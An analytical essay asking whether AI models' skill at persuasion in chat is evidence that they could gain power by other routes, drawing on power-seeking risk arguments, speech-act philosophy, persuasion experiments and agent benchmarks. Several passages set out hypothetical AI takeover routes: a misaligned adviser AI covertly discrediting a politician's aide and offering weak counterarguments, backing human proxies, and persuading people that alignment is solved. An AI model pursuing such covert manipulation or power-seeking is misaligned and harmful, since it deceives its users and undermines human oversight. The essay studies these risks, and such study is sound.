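# Whether an AI's success at persuasion shows that it could gain power by other means

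## The inference from persuasion to power, and the objection to it

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text to produce text. In conversation, they can change what people believe and sometimes what people do. They learn from text how people persuade, bargain and organise, and they evidently use some of this knowledge when they talk to people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence reason that a more capable model could therefore use the rest to get money, allies and eventually control.

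Critics of this reasoning object that conversation is a special case, because the text a model produces is also the means of influence. Nobody can build a factory or keep an alliance together with text alone. Both sides can accept that models persuade, but they disagree about how much this shows about anything else a model might do.

### What a model learns, and when

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. The model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, states that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks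 or months.

A language model's training text includes complaint letters, campaign speeches, trial transcripts and novels, which record attempts to influence people and often what happened next. A network that predicts such text well has to learn regularities in how people, groups and institutions behave and what sways them (textual social knowledge). Pretraining scores a model only on how well its predictions match existing text, not on whether it influences anyone.

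Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. Developers may give the model worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's preferences between answers or, for tasks with verifiable results such as maths problems and code, on automatic checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human preferences may reward a model for manipulating its users. If a chatbot persuades well, part of its skill may therefore come from rewards for pleasing people, so its success doesn't cleanly measure what it learned from text. A model may also gain skills in post-training that it lacked after pretraining, if developers find a way to score them.

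Developers also connect models to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and call the result an AI agent. An agent still produces text, but software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search, making a purchase or executing a program. "It only writes" is therefore a poor description of current systems, and the objection needs to be stated more carefully.

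### Power, routes to it, and representative cases

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money, computing hardware, political office and a loyal following all fit this definition. A route to power is a series of steps by which an agent uses what it can already do to gain more of these things. The route is mediated when further actions, people, institutions or physical processes come between the text a model produces and the intended result.

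Carlsmith lists eleven factors that would affect whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds, including secrecy, hacking, computing resources, money, automated infrastructure and human labour. Persuasion is one way to obtain labour, alongside payment, promises and coercion. It also plays a part in social influence, which covers steering political debate and lobbying. Most of the other factors require more than persuasion. Developing a new technology, for example, can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which take time.

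Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, made similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers", with social manipulation separate from strategising and economic productivity. Listing them separately suggests that an AI might have one without the others. Bostrom also allows that one skill could lead to another, since an AI with strong skill in AI research might be able to build itself social skills. Anyone arguing from persuasion to power would have to show the reverse, that social skill leads to the other skills, and Bostrom's example doesn't support that.

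A case is representative of others when its success depends on the same conditions as theirs. Somebody who cooks well for four friends can probably cook for six. The dinner is much weaker evidence that they could run a restaurant, where success also depends on rent, suppliers and staff. A case is therefore representative only of particular targets, and chat might represent sales negotiation quite well but warehouse management badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Whether persuasion in a laboratory carries over to ordinary life is one instance of that gap. The objection concerns a different gap, between persuasion and other ways of gaining power, which would remain even if the laboratory results carried over perfectly.

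### Why arguments about catastrophic risk raise the question

Carlsmith argues in six premises that advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity. The systems that worry him have three properties. First, they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done at a high level, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Second, they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Third, they have what he calls strategic awareness, which means that the models of the world they use in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

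Text seems to supply much of the knowledge this requires. Carlsmith remarks that training on large collections of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. But his definition also requires the system to use its picture of the world to make plans, and to make them in order to further its objectives. A program that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one does not meet that definition.

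Knowing how power works is different from acting on that knowledge, and persuasion is the most readily available example of a model doing both. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied persuasion at scale, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states its main result in its title. Other abilities, such as winning control of a company, are harder to measure. Carlsmith does not rest his case on persuasion. He calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales, and says that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own abilities.

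### The inference in four premises

Set out in full, the reasoning from persuasion to power runs as follows.

1. Language models learn from text what influences people.
2. In conversation they use this knowledge, and people change their beliefs or conduct as a result.
3. So textual social knowledge does not stay on the page. It becomes effective action.
4. So the same knowledge, in a sufficiently capable model, would also serve to acquire resources and build coalitions, meaning groups of parties with partly conflicting interests who act together.

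The third claim follows easily from the first two, provided that the knowledge the AI uses in conversation came from text. Nearly all the risk of error is in the step from the third claim to the fourth, which people take in two different ways.

One version of the inference holds that a model need not be good at anything else if it can persuade people who already have money, offices and staff. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leaders is enough, because they influence everyone below them. A highly persuasive AI could then push world politics towards more data centres, lighter regulation and faster progress in robotics, each of which would give it more power.

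The other argument treats persuasion as a sample of the model's abilities. If a model succeeds at persuasion in chat, it can turn what it learned from text into results, and the argument concludes that it could probably do the same when bargaining, investing or running an organisation. Someone can accept the lever argument and reject the sample argument, or the reverse. The objection applies mainly to the sample argument.

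*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the lever argument with unusual confidence. It responds to a friend of the author who thought that power is close to an efficient market, because people notice new tactics and push back, whereas software does not. The essay replies that humans such as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte have taken over states, so an AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. It could back many of them and shift its support to whoever made progress. These men may have been lucky in their timing, but Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opening, and an AI could wait too. The AI might not need a mass following at first. Winning over the head of one AI company would give it access to the code that the company's models write for customers, and to the many people who talk to those models.

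The historical examples are weaker support than the essay suggests. Bonaparte had an army and Lenin had a party, so their careers show what persuasion can achieve when combined with organisation and force, but not how much persuasion contributed. Using a portfolio of proxies also adds risk, since each one that fails is another chance for the AI to be discovered, and Carlsmith counts secrecy among the things a bid for power depends on. One commenter on the essay asked what an AI that could persuade anyone, but could not run a civilisation without people, would do with its power. Another replied that it would convince everyone that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, was solved, and would then speed up work on the robots it needed. That is a fair answer, though humans would still have to carry out the physical steps.

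*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* pictures a persuasive AI as a politician's adviser rather than a salesman making a pitch. In its example, the AI has been right many times, including about an infrastructure bill on which the politician wrongly ignored its advice. Over a month, it builds a false case against a long-serving human aide, partly in conversation and partly through a think-tank report, constituents' emails and remarks by the politician's own staff. When the politician asks for the counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest ones.

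This story makes influence over a government easier to imagine than a single brilliant speech would, but it describes something very different from a chat. The AI has influence over the politician because it has a record of sound practical advice, works inside the office, and controls what its user sees. An experiment in which a stranger talks to a chatbot for ten minutes tests none of these, so the details that make the story more believable also make it rely less on the evidence from conversation.

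An AI's persuasion may add to the power of the people who use or control it rather than its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that persuasive AI will consolidate the influence of corporations, campaigns and states that already command the most resources, or of the firms that build and control the systems. To conclude that an AI would gain power for itself, one must also assume that it pursues its own ends and can keep the power it gains.

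### The objection in four premises

The objection starts from the difference between chat and everything else.

1. In chat, the text a model produces is itself the influencing act, a kind of case that philosophers of language study under the name of speech acts.
2. On other routes to power, producing text is only a first step.
3. Success at the later steps depends on conditions that chat does not test.
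4. So success in chat says little about success on those routes.

A model can persuade an official that the country needs more data centres with the right words, but to get one built for itself, it needs a lender, a site, a grid connection, chips and a reliable contractor. Some of the steps also require legal standing, because a contract binds only if someone whom the law recognises as a party signs it. The project can fail at any of these points even if everyone involved found the pitch convincing.

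Several well-known arguments resemble this objection but differ from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capability from effects on society, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. But that chain applies to the deployment of any AI product, including persuasive chatbots, so it gives no reason to treat persuasion differently from other abilities, as the objection must. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a supercomputer and a human to that between a human and a mouse; Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. His doubt is also about ability and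 power in general.

The knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model identifies the right action and how often it takes it, is more relevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers three explanations for such a gap in reasoning about what other people believe and want. The model may lack the ability, it may use the ability only when a question looks like a test of it, or it may represent the relevant facts but have nothing connecting them to its choice of action. The book finds some support for the second explanation in the success of prompts that explicitly ask for the reasoning. If that explanation is right, better prompting or further training could close much of the gap, and skill in conversation would be fair evidence of unused skill in other tasks. If the third is right, it would be poor evidence, because a model could talk well about other people's motives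 and still not take them into account when it acts.

Two of the objection's premises can be challenged. The second is too broad, because text can also take effect directly without persuading anyone, as when a computer runs a hacker's commands. The third has a more serious problem. Many of the later steps on mediated routes consist of persuading people, such as the lender and the contractor, and to that extent chat does test one of the conditions for success.

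### A strong form and a weak form

How much that difficulty matters depends on what "little" means in the objection's conclusion. It could mean that success in chat is no evidence about mediated routes (the strong form of the objection), or that it is some evidence, but less than it seems to someone who assumes chat is representative (the weak form).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Let M stand for "this model could succeed on a given mediated route" and C for "this model persuades well in chat". Then

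odds of M given C = prior odds of M × P(C if M) / P(C if not M).

In the strong form, the last fraction equals 1, so learning C changes nothing. In the weak form, it is slightly above 1.

Let M be the claim that a model could manage the mediated route. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of M is 10 per cent and that every model that could manage this route also persuades well. If 80 per cent of the models that could not manage it persuade well too, success in chat raises the probability of M only to about 12 per cent. If only 20 per cent do, it rises to about 36 per cent. The two sides in effect disagree about how common good persuaders are among models that would fail at every later step, and researchers can look for such models. On these assumptions, failure in chat would be more informative than success, because it would rule M out.

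The strong form is hard to defend. If even one step of a route requires persuading someone, and models differ in how well they persuade, the fraction will normally exceed 1. The strong form becomes easier to defend only once nearly every advanced model persuades well, because persuasion then no longer separates the models that can do more from those that cannot, and the fraction falls back towards 1.

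The weak form limits only what one may conclude from AI systems' success in conversation. It is compatible with their gaining a great deal of power, by persuasion or otherwise. It also leaves the lever argument mostly intact, since a model that works through human proxies leaves the later steps to them. The doubt is then about whether the proxies are capable and stay loyal.

Both forms of the objection depend on the first premise, that in chat the text itself is the act of influence. But a message persuades only when a reader takes it in, believes it and perhaps acts on it, and a model controls none of those steps. If persuasion also requires steps beyond the text, then chat and the mediated routes differ in degree, and anyone raising the objection has to say how large the difference is.

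## Whether producing text is already the act of influence

The objection's first premise is that a model has completed the act of influence once it has written a persuasive message, whereas a model that writes a business plan has only begun to act. Philosophers have long disagreed about how many of an action's consequences count as part of it, and their distinctions help to show what is special about chat.

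### Arguing and persuading

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things a person does with a sentence. One of his examples is "You can't do that." Saying those words with their ordinary meaning is a locutionary act. In saying them, the speaker also protests, which is an illocutionary act, like warning, ordering or promising. If the other person then stops, the speaker has stopped him by saying them. Austin calls this a perlocutionary act, one that affects someone's feelings, thoughts or actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), the distinction now has something like canonical status.

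Persuading is what Austin calls a perlocutionary act, one defined by its effect on the listener. He points out that a speaker can argue by using the words "I argue that", but can't convince a listener by using the words "I convince you that". He also says that a judge who hears someone's words should be able to decide which locutionary acts (saying something) and illocutionary acts (what is done in saying it, such as arguing) the speaker performed, but not which effects the speaker achieved. Similarly, a chat transcript records what a model argued but doesn't establish whether it persuaded anyone. To find that out, researchers have to ask the people it talked to and compare their answers with those of people who had a different conversation.

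Taken literally, then, the first premise is false. Producing text is arguing, and at most an attempt to persuade. Austin holds that even a warning requires uptake, meaning that the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense. Persuasion requires more than uptake, because a listener can understand an argument perfectly and still reject it.

Philosophers also dispute whether a language model can argue or warn at all. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that some hold that these systems cannot genuinely perform speech acts, and others that they may manage only assertions. Austin observes that almost any utterance can produce a perlocutionary effect in the right circumstances, whether or not the speaker intended it. A reader may therefore change her mind because of a model's output even if that output doesn't count as an assertion. The dispute matters less for persuasion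 than for orders, contracts and verdicts, which work only if the words count as the right kind of act by someone entitled to perform it.

### How far an act extends

Someone defending the premise could reply that people credit speakers with the effects of their words. "She persuaded him" describes something she did. But people credit agents with the effects of other actions just as readily. In Austin's example, a man moved his finger, pulled a trigger, fired a gun and shot a donkey, and any of these may be a correct description of what he did.

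The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of an action can stretch to include its consequences or shrink to leave them out. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, retells Feinberg's example of Peter, who opens a door and startles Paul, who dies of a heart attack. One can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul or that he killed Paul. Each description includes more of the consequences than the one before.

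Donald Davidson drew a more radical conclusion from such cases. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Davidson argues that moving her hand and killing the king are a single act, because once she has moved her hand, the poison kills him without her doing anything further. "She moved her hand" and "she killed the king" describe the same event, but the second description includes its result. In this sense all actions are basic acts, which the agent doesn't perform by doing something else. For human beings, these are movements of the body, in a broad sense that includes speaking.

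On Davidson's account, a language model's basic act is producing text. Davidson also requires that an agent do something intentionally, and whether a model does is an open question, but one can compare routes to power without settling it. "The model persuaded a voter" and "the model got a data centre built" both describe the model's output by its consequences. The verb "persuade" leaves out the listener's contribution, much as "built" leaves out the bricklayers' contribution when people say that a company built a factory. Having a convenient verb for persuasion is therefore no reason to treat it as more complete in itself than getting a data centre built.

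Other philosophers doubt that the basic act is as secure as this suggests. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, quotes Davidson's remark that "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature", and answers with the case of a patient who tries to move a paralysed arm and fails. The body is part of nature too, so perhaps people never do more than try. A model's output can fail just as early, for instance if a developer's filter blocks a reply before the user sees it. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) rejects the division between a movement and its effects, on the grounds that walking and skiing extend beyond the body and nobody can walk without a surface that pushes back. Conversation may well be like that, since each turn depends on the other person's last reply. If so, the model's text is only part of the activity, because the listener is part of it too.

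A more serious difficulty is that the accordion effect doesn't extend easily to what other people do in response. As Fockner notes, causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Austin thought that there is a natural break between speech and its consequences that physical action lacks. A moving finger and the trigger it moves are both movements, but the consequences of saying something are not normally further acts of saying. He also thought that those consequences come about through linguistic conventions and one person's influence on another, a fundamentally different kind of causing from physical pressure. Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally causes another person's free act by creating the conditions for it can be responsible for that act in the same way as for the more distant results of her own movements. But this is a claim about blame, and someone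 may be fully to blame for an outcome that she had little chance of bringing about.

Austin's break between words and everything they bring about doesn't save the premise, because a changed mind and the factory are both effects of words. It does suggest that the links in a chain are of different sorts. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), a paper about software agents that exchange messages, holds that speech acts differ from other actions because they aim mostly at the hearer's state of mind. Success in conversation is therefore better evidence that an AI can change a state of mind, such as a lender's opinion of a project, than that it can bring about a physical result, such as laying the project's concrete foundations.

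### What stands between the text and the result

If a route is mediated whenever something further has to happen between the text and the result, then even chat is slightly mediated, because the listener has to read, understand and agree. The degree of mediation depends on the result in question. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates the effects that occur when someone speaks, often on the people in the conversation, from those that come later. A chat can shift an opinion while it is happening, but a vote three weeks afterwards is a later effect, so the route to the vote is more mediated.

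Persuasive text influences no one until somebody reads it, however good its argument. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take from political science the point that a voter must receive a message before she can accept it, and they measured how hard it is to get people to receive one. They advertised a conversation with a chatbot through Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) made two or more statements to the chatbot. An earlier advertisement that offered no payment cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the user made at least one statement.

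Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison heavily favours chatbots because it assumes that they would be as effective in ordinary life as in a survey, but that advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their survey effect, the lowest estimate from the twelve experts consulted. At the median expert's estimate of 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 a vote. Advertisers can reach people cheaply by interrupting them, while reaching them with a chatbot is expensive because it has to wait for them to start talking.

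In a survey experiment, the researchers provide the AI's audience. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited its participants through Prolific, a service that finds people to take surveys. They had to stay on the conversation page for at least 30 seconds, and the survey moved them on automatically after 500 seconds. Someone who would have ignored the same argument in a letter therefore reads it and types a reply.

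Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared a single persuasive chat with covert persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat inside a survey. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), and the single chat moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert campaign, too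 little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the single chat.

Part of the gap arose because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to forty per cent of the covert group. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many links to everyday concerns, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics to the platform when exposure proved low. The platform also removed a reply's closing paragraph before the user saw it if a second model judged that the paragraph's mention of basic income was forced.

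Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Assuming the unexposed participants did not change their views at all, the average shift among the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the shift from the single chat. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the chatbot made at most one passing remark in a relevant session, whereas the single chat was entirely about the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. A chatbot with hidden instructions could therefore persuade people once someone had arranged for them to discuss the right subject.

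### Text that takes effect without persuading

A command typed into a computer can take effect without anyone reading it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a US appeals court explained why a program for decrypting films on DVD might deserve less free-speech protection than a recipe. It reasoned that a recipe or blueprint has no effect until a person understands it, decides to use it and acts, whereas code can make a computer do something almost at once. The court conceded that somebody still has to run the program, but thought this could take as little as a single click. An AI agent may be able to run the program without a person clicking anything.

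A market order, an instruction to buy or sell at the best available price, is nearly as direct. Exchanges and brokers have automated most of the work, so the sender needs an account with money in it. The trade goes through quickly, but whether it made money becomes clear later and depends on what everyone else in the market does.

A year before *Corley*, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, the same court had considered a case that fell between a market order and advice. A company called AVCO sold a program that displayed "buy" and "sell" signals for currency trading, and told its customers to follow them without second-guessing. The court held that the program was not relevantly different from a system that traded electronically, even though it used words as triggers and a person as the conduit, because the customer was supposed to act on each signal mechanically.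 Yet AVCO also complained that the regulator's evidence about the program's performance came from customers who had not followed the signals, which suggests that people do not reliably follow instructions even when they have paid for them.

A general's written order can direct many people who have little freedom to refuse. Austin distinguishes "I ordered him and he obeyed" from "I got him to obey", because the second suggests that the speaker used something besides the order, such as an inducement or personal influence. A general relies mostly on rank. The same order from a stranger would have no authority, however well it was written, though a skilled forger might pass it off as the general's. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* mentions military commands in a closing caveat, along with orders to waiters and doctors' instructions to patients, and does not extend its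 treatment of the trading signals to all such language.

A court filing starts a procedure. A clerk has to accept it, the other side may answer it, and a judge decides. The judge's decision depends partly on argument, so persuasion matters at that stage, but only for someone who was entitled to file.

The counts in the table include the person to whom the text is addressed.

| Text | Parties who must still act | Standing needed | Speed of feedback | Can a mistake be undone? |
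|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive letter nobody reads | One: the reader, who never does | None | None arrives | Yes, by writing again |
| Chat with a paid survey participant | One: the participant | None | Seconds, as a reply | Often, in the next message |
| Command typed into a computer | None, if the software runs it as written | Permission to use the machine, unless the writer breaks in | Usually seconds | Sometimes, but not if it erases the only copy of a file |
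| Market order | At least two: an exchange or broker, and a trader on the other side, often automated | An account with funds | Seconds for the trade, longer for the profit | Only by trading back at the new price |
| General's written order | Many: officers and soldiers down the chain | Military rank | Hours or days | The general can countermand it, but not bring back the dead |
| Court filing | At least three: a clerk, the other side and a judge | Being a party to the case, or a party's lawyer | Weeks to years | Often by amendment, until a deadline or final judgment |

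Text can also take effect quickly outside chat. A computer command acts more directly than any conversation, and a market order can act faster than most. Anyone who sets conversation aside because its output is already the means of influence would also have to set aside hacking and trading, and both are ways an AI might gain power. The objection therefore can't rest on a simple division between chat and everything else.

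The table also leaves out how free each party is to refuse. A computer executes any valid command, and a soldier has little choice about a lawful order, but a survey participant can disagree with everything the model writes and still be paid. In this respect, persuading someone in a chat is harder than issuing a command and more like winning over a lender or a contractor. This supports the view that persuasion is a fairly representative case.

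Chat is distinctive because it combines a short path from text to influence, a listener who is already present, and no need for an official position. The model also didn't need to pass for a person in the first of two survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, where a chatbot that called itself an AI was about as persuasive on immigration policy as one that claimed to be human, both immediately and five weeks later. But being heard without an official position is different from being trusted, as the AI that advised a politician was in the earlier example.

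Chat also gives a model several chances to adjust. In that experiment, the median conversation contained four turns from the participant and five from the chatbot, which wrote 258 words in all. Few generals or litigants get this much feedback on their words before they have to write more. The feedback is imperfect, because a participant may be agreeing out of politeness, but it arrives while the model can still try another argument.

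The defensible form of the first premise is therefore limited to cases where a model talks to someone who is already listening and the aim is to change that person's mind. In such cases, once the model has produced the text, the result depends only on that person's response, and the model needs no recognised position to make the attempt.

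## What text can teach about persuading and about other routes to power

A model may also learn persuasion more directly than other ways of gaining power. Its training text contains examples of persuasion, such as speeches, sales letters and debates where the other side replies. The text also contains a great deal about building companies and holding alliances together, but most of that is description. A model could learn persuasion by imitation, but would have to work out the other skills from descriptions. If so, a model that persuades well might still manage people poorly, even on a route to power with very few steps.

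### Specimens and reports

Pretraining gives a model practice at producing whatever text comes next. When that text is a fundraising letter, the model practises writing fundraising letters, which is itself a way of raising money. A biography of a shipping magnate only reports on the shipping business, so the model practises writing biographies and learns about shipping only as far as this helps it predict the next sentence.

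Written examples of persuasion also tend to contain most of what a learner needs. They include the argument, the tone and often signs of the intended reader, and sometimes they come with a record of whether they worked. On the Reddit forum Change My View, for example, people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster marks the replies that changed their mind. But most speeches and sales letters survive without any record of whom they persuaded, so a model learns more about what persuaders write than about what works.

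Some of the work involved in other routes to power is also done in text. Computer code is the clearest example, because the program is the text. Managers, diplomats and lawyers also do much of their work in writing, and their emails, contracts and negotiation transcripts are examples of running organisations and making deals. US regulators published hundreds of thousands of emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and developers have included them in training data. But an email ordering eighty more units shows a learner the decision without the stock count, the supplier's record or the options the manager rejected.

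Persuasion therefore differs from other routes to power only in how much of it text can teach. Text should teach an activity better when more of the activity, its circumstances and its results appear in writing. Much of this is written down for persuasion by letter and for programming, but little is for holding a quarrelsome board of directors together. We can test this by checking whether models describe an activity better than they perform it when text offers mostly reports of it.

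### Whether descriptions add up to a skill

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that no quantity of facts amounts to a skill, and he distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". He imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The weak player memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too.

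This helps the objection less than it might seem to. Ryle's examples of knowing how include persuading juries, alongside cooking omelettes and designing dresses, so on his account persuasion, like management, is a skill and not a set of stored facts. He thinks people acquire such skills through practice that someone corrects, helped by examples and precepts. Pretraining is also corrected practice, but it is practice at writing. A model that has read a million sales letters may therefore know how to write them, but whether it knows how to persuade depends on how much persuasion requires beyond good writing. Ryle also points out that giving good advice about behaviour is a different skill from behaving well, so a chatbot's excellent business plan is evidence of skill at advising rather than at running a business.

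The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, knowing how to swim is knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way to swim. They answer Ryle's regress by denying that people must deliberately consider a fact to use it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deliberately considering it.

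An obvious counterexample is a beginner who watches a swimmer and hears from an instructor, correctly, that this is a way she could swim too. She now knows the relevant fact but still can't swim. Defenders of the view answer that she knows it only as something she has observed, and lacks a "practical mode of presentation" of it. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the phrase just means know-how. Carlotta Pavese made the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. For an AI agent, "email the supplier" may be one of those operations, but the agent would have to break "keep the supplier's trust" down further before management books could help.

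On either view, a model that has read only descriptions of a task could explain it perfectly and then fail at it. The views differ on what the model is missing. If Ryle is right, it lacks the skill and has to acquire it by practice. If Stanley and Williamson are right, it may already have every fact it needs, but in a form that it can recite and not use, so a better prompt or a little training might be enough.

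### The octopus on the cable

A well-known argument goes further and denies that a system that learned only from text would get even the explanation right. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two people on separate islands who talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts one of them off and answers in that person's place. It gets by in ordinary chat, but *To Dissect an Octopus* retells two requests that are supposed to expose it. In one, the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. In the other, she has grabbed a couple of sticks to fend off an angry bear and asks for advice.

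The octopus thought experiment is about what a text-only learner can know and mean, and it predicts that such a learner will give bad advice. It sounds like the objection because the octopus can chat but can't help with a physical task. But the octopus doesn't have to build or fight anything itself. The islander has hands, so the octopus only has to send the right words.

That prediction has not held up. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the argument as covering models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, yet current chatbots give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. One reason is that their training text includes safety leaflets and engineering manuals, while the octopus had only the messages between two friends. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also suggests that a capable enough learner can form hypotheses about what sort of process produced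 the text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that text-trained models' representations of words map onto vision models' representations of images closely enough to pick out the right visual concept from text alone. Many recent models also train on images.

*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that models now pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. The octopus could presumably keep up its deception too. Whether that would amount to understanding is a separate dispute, and *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) criticizes the octopus test for sharing the Turing test's weaknesses. The lesson about power is that a model can learn to advise on physical tasks without ever having done them, so the objection has to rest on a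 difference between advising and doing.

### Knowing the right move and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared what a model worked out with what it did next. They used a standard choice problem called a multi-armed bandit. The model faces a row of buttons, each paying random amounts around an average that the model doesn't know, and it has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A common algorithm for this, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score of the form

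score = average payoff so far + c × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. Rarely tried buttons get a larger bonus, and untried buttons come first. The algorithm then presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, it worked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. Of those times, it pressed that button in only 21 per cent and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58 per cent (64 per cent in the paper's introduction).

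In this experiment, the model presses a button by writing its colour. No person, institution or physical process stands between the text and the result, yet the knowing-doing gap still appears, so the long chains of steps that the objection emphasises can't be the cause here. The problem seems to be exploration, because when the researchers had the same model try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB.

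Most decisions have no formula for the right answer, so a bad result could mean either that the model misread the situation or that it read it correctly and acted badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates these with a task in which a model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions, including demand, port congestion and the supplier's health, worsen and recover over time. The model can't see them directly, but they leave noisy signs on a weekly dashboard. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. With each order, the model must write down its assessment of the conditions, and another model checks which problems it names.

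Deb and Krishnan compared the model's costs with those of two fixed policies. One ignores the signs and always orders up to the same target. The other sees the same dashboard as the model, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the cheapest option across about 200 simulated futures. They define

skill = (cost of ignoring the signs − model's cost) / (cost of ignoring the signs − cost of the Bayesian policy).

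In one run, ignoring the signs cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy cost $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives it a skill of 0.26.

Over 200 runs, four models noticed between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok and DeepSeek were the quickest to notice trouble, but they would have done better on average by ignoring the signs. In the runs with long-lasting trouble, stock still ran short in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks when a model had correctly named a problem.

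The shortage figures are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. Stock ran short more often in weeks when a model named the problem than in weeks when it missed one, because the worst weeks are also the easiest to notice. A shortage can also result from an order made weeks earlier. Some models failed by doing too much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by flying goods in, locking freight rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, and it was still paying for these measures after the canal reopened. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port but relied on 104 units in transit that the congestion was delaying, and ordered nothing more. It was out of stock for the last four weeks of the run.

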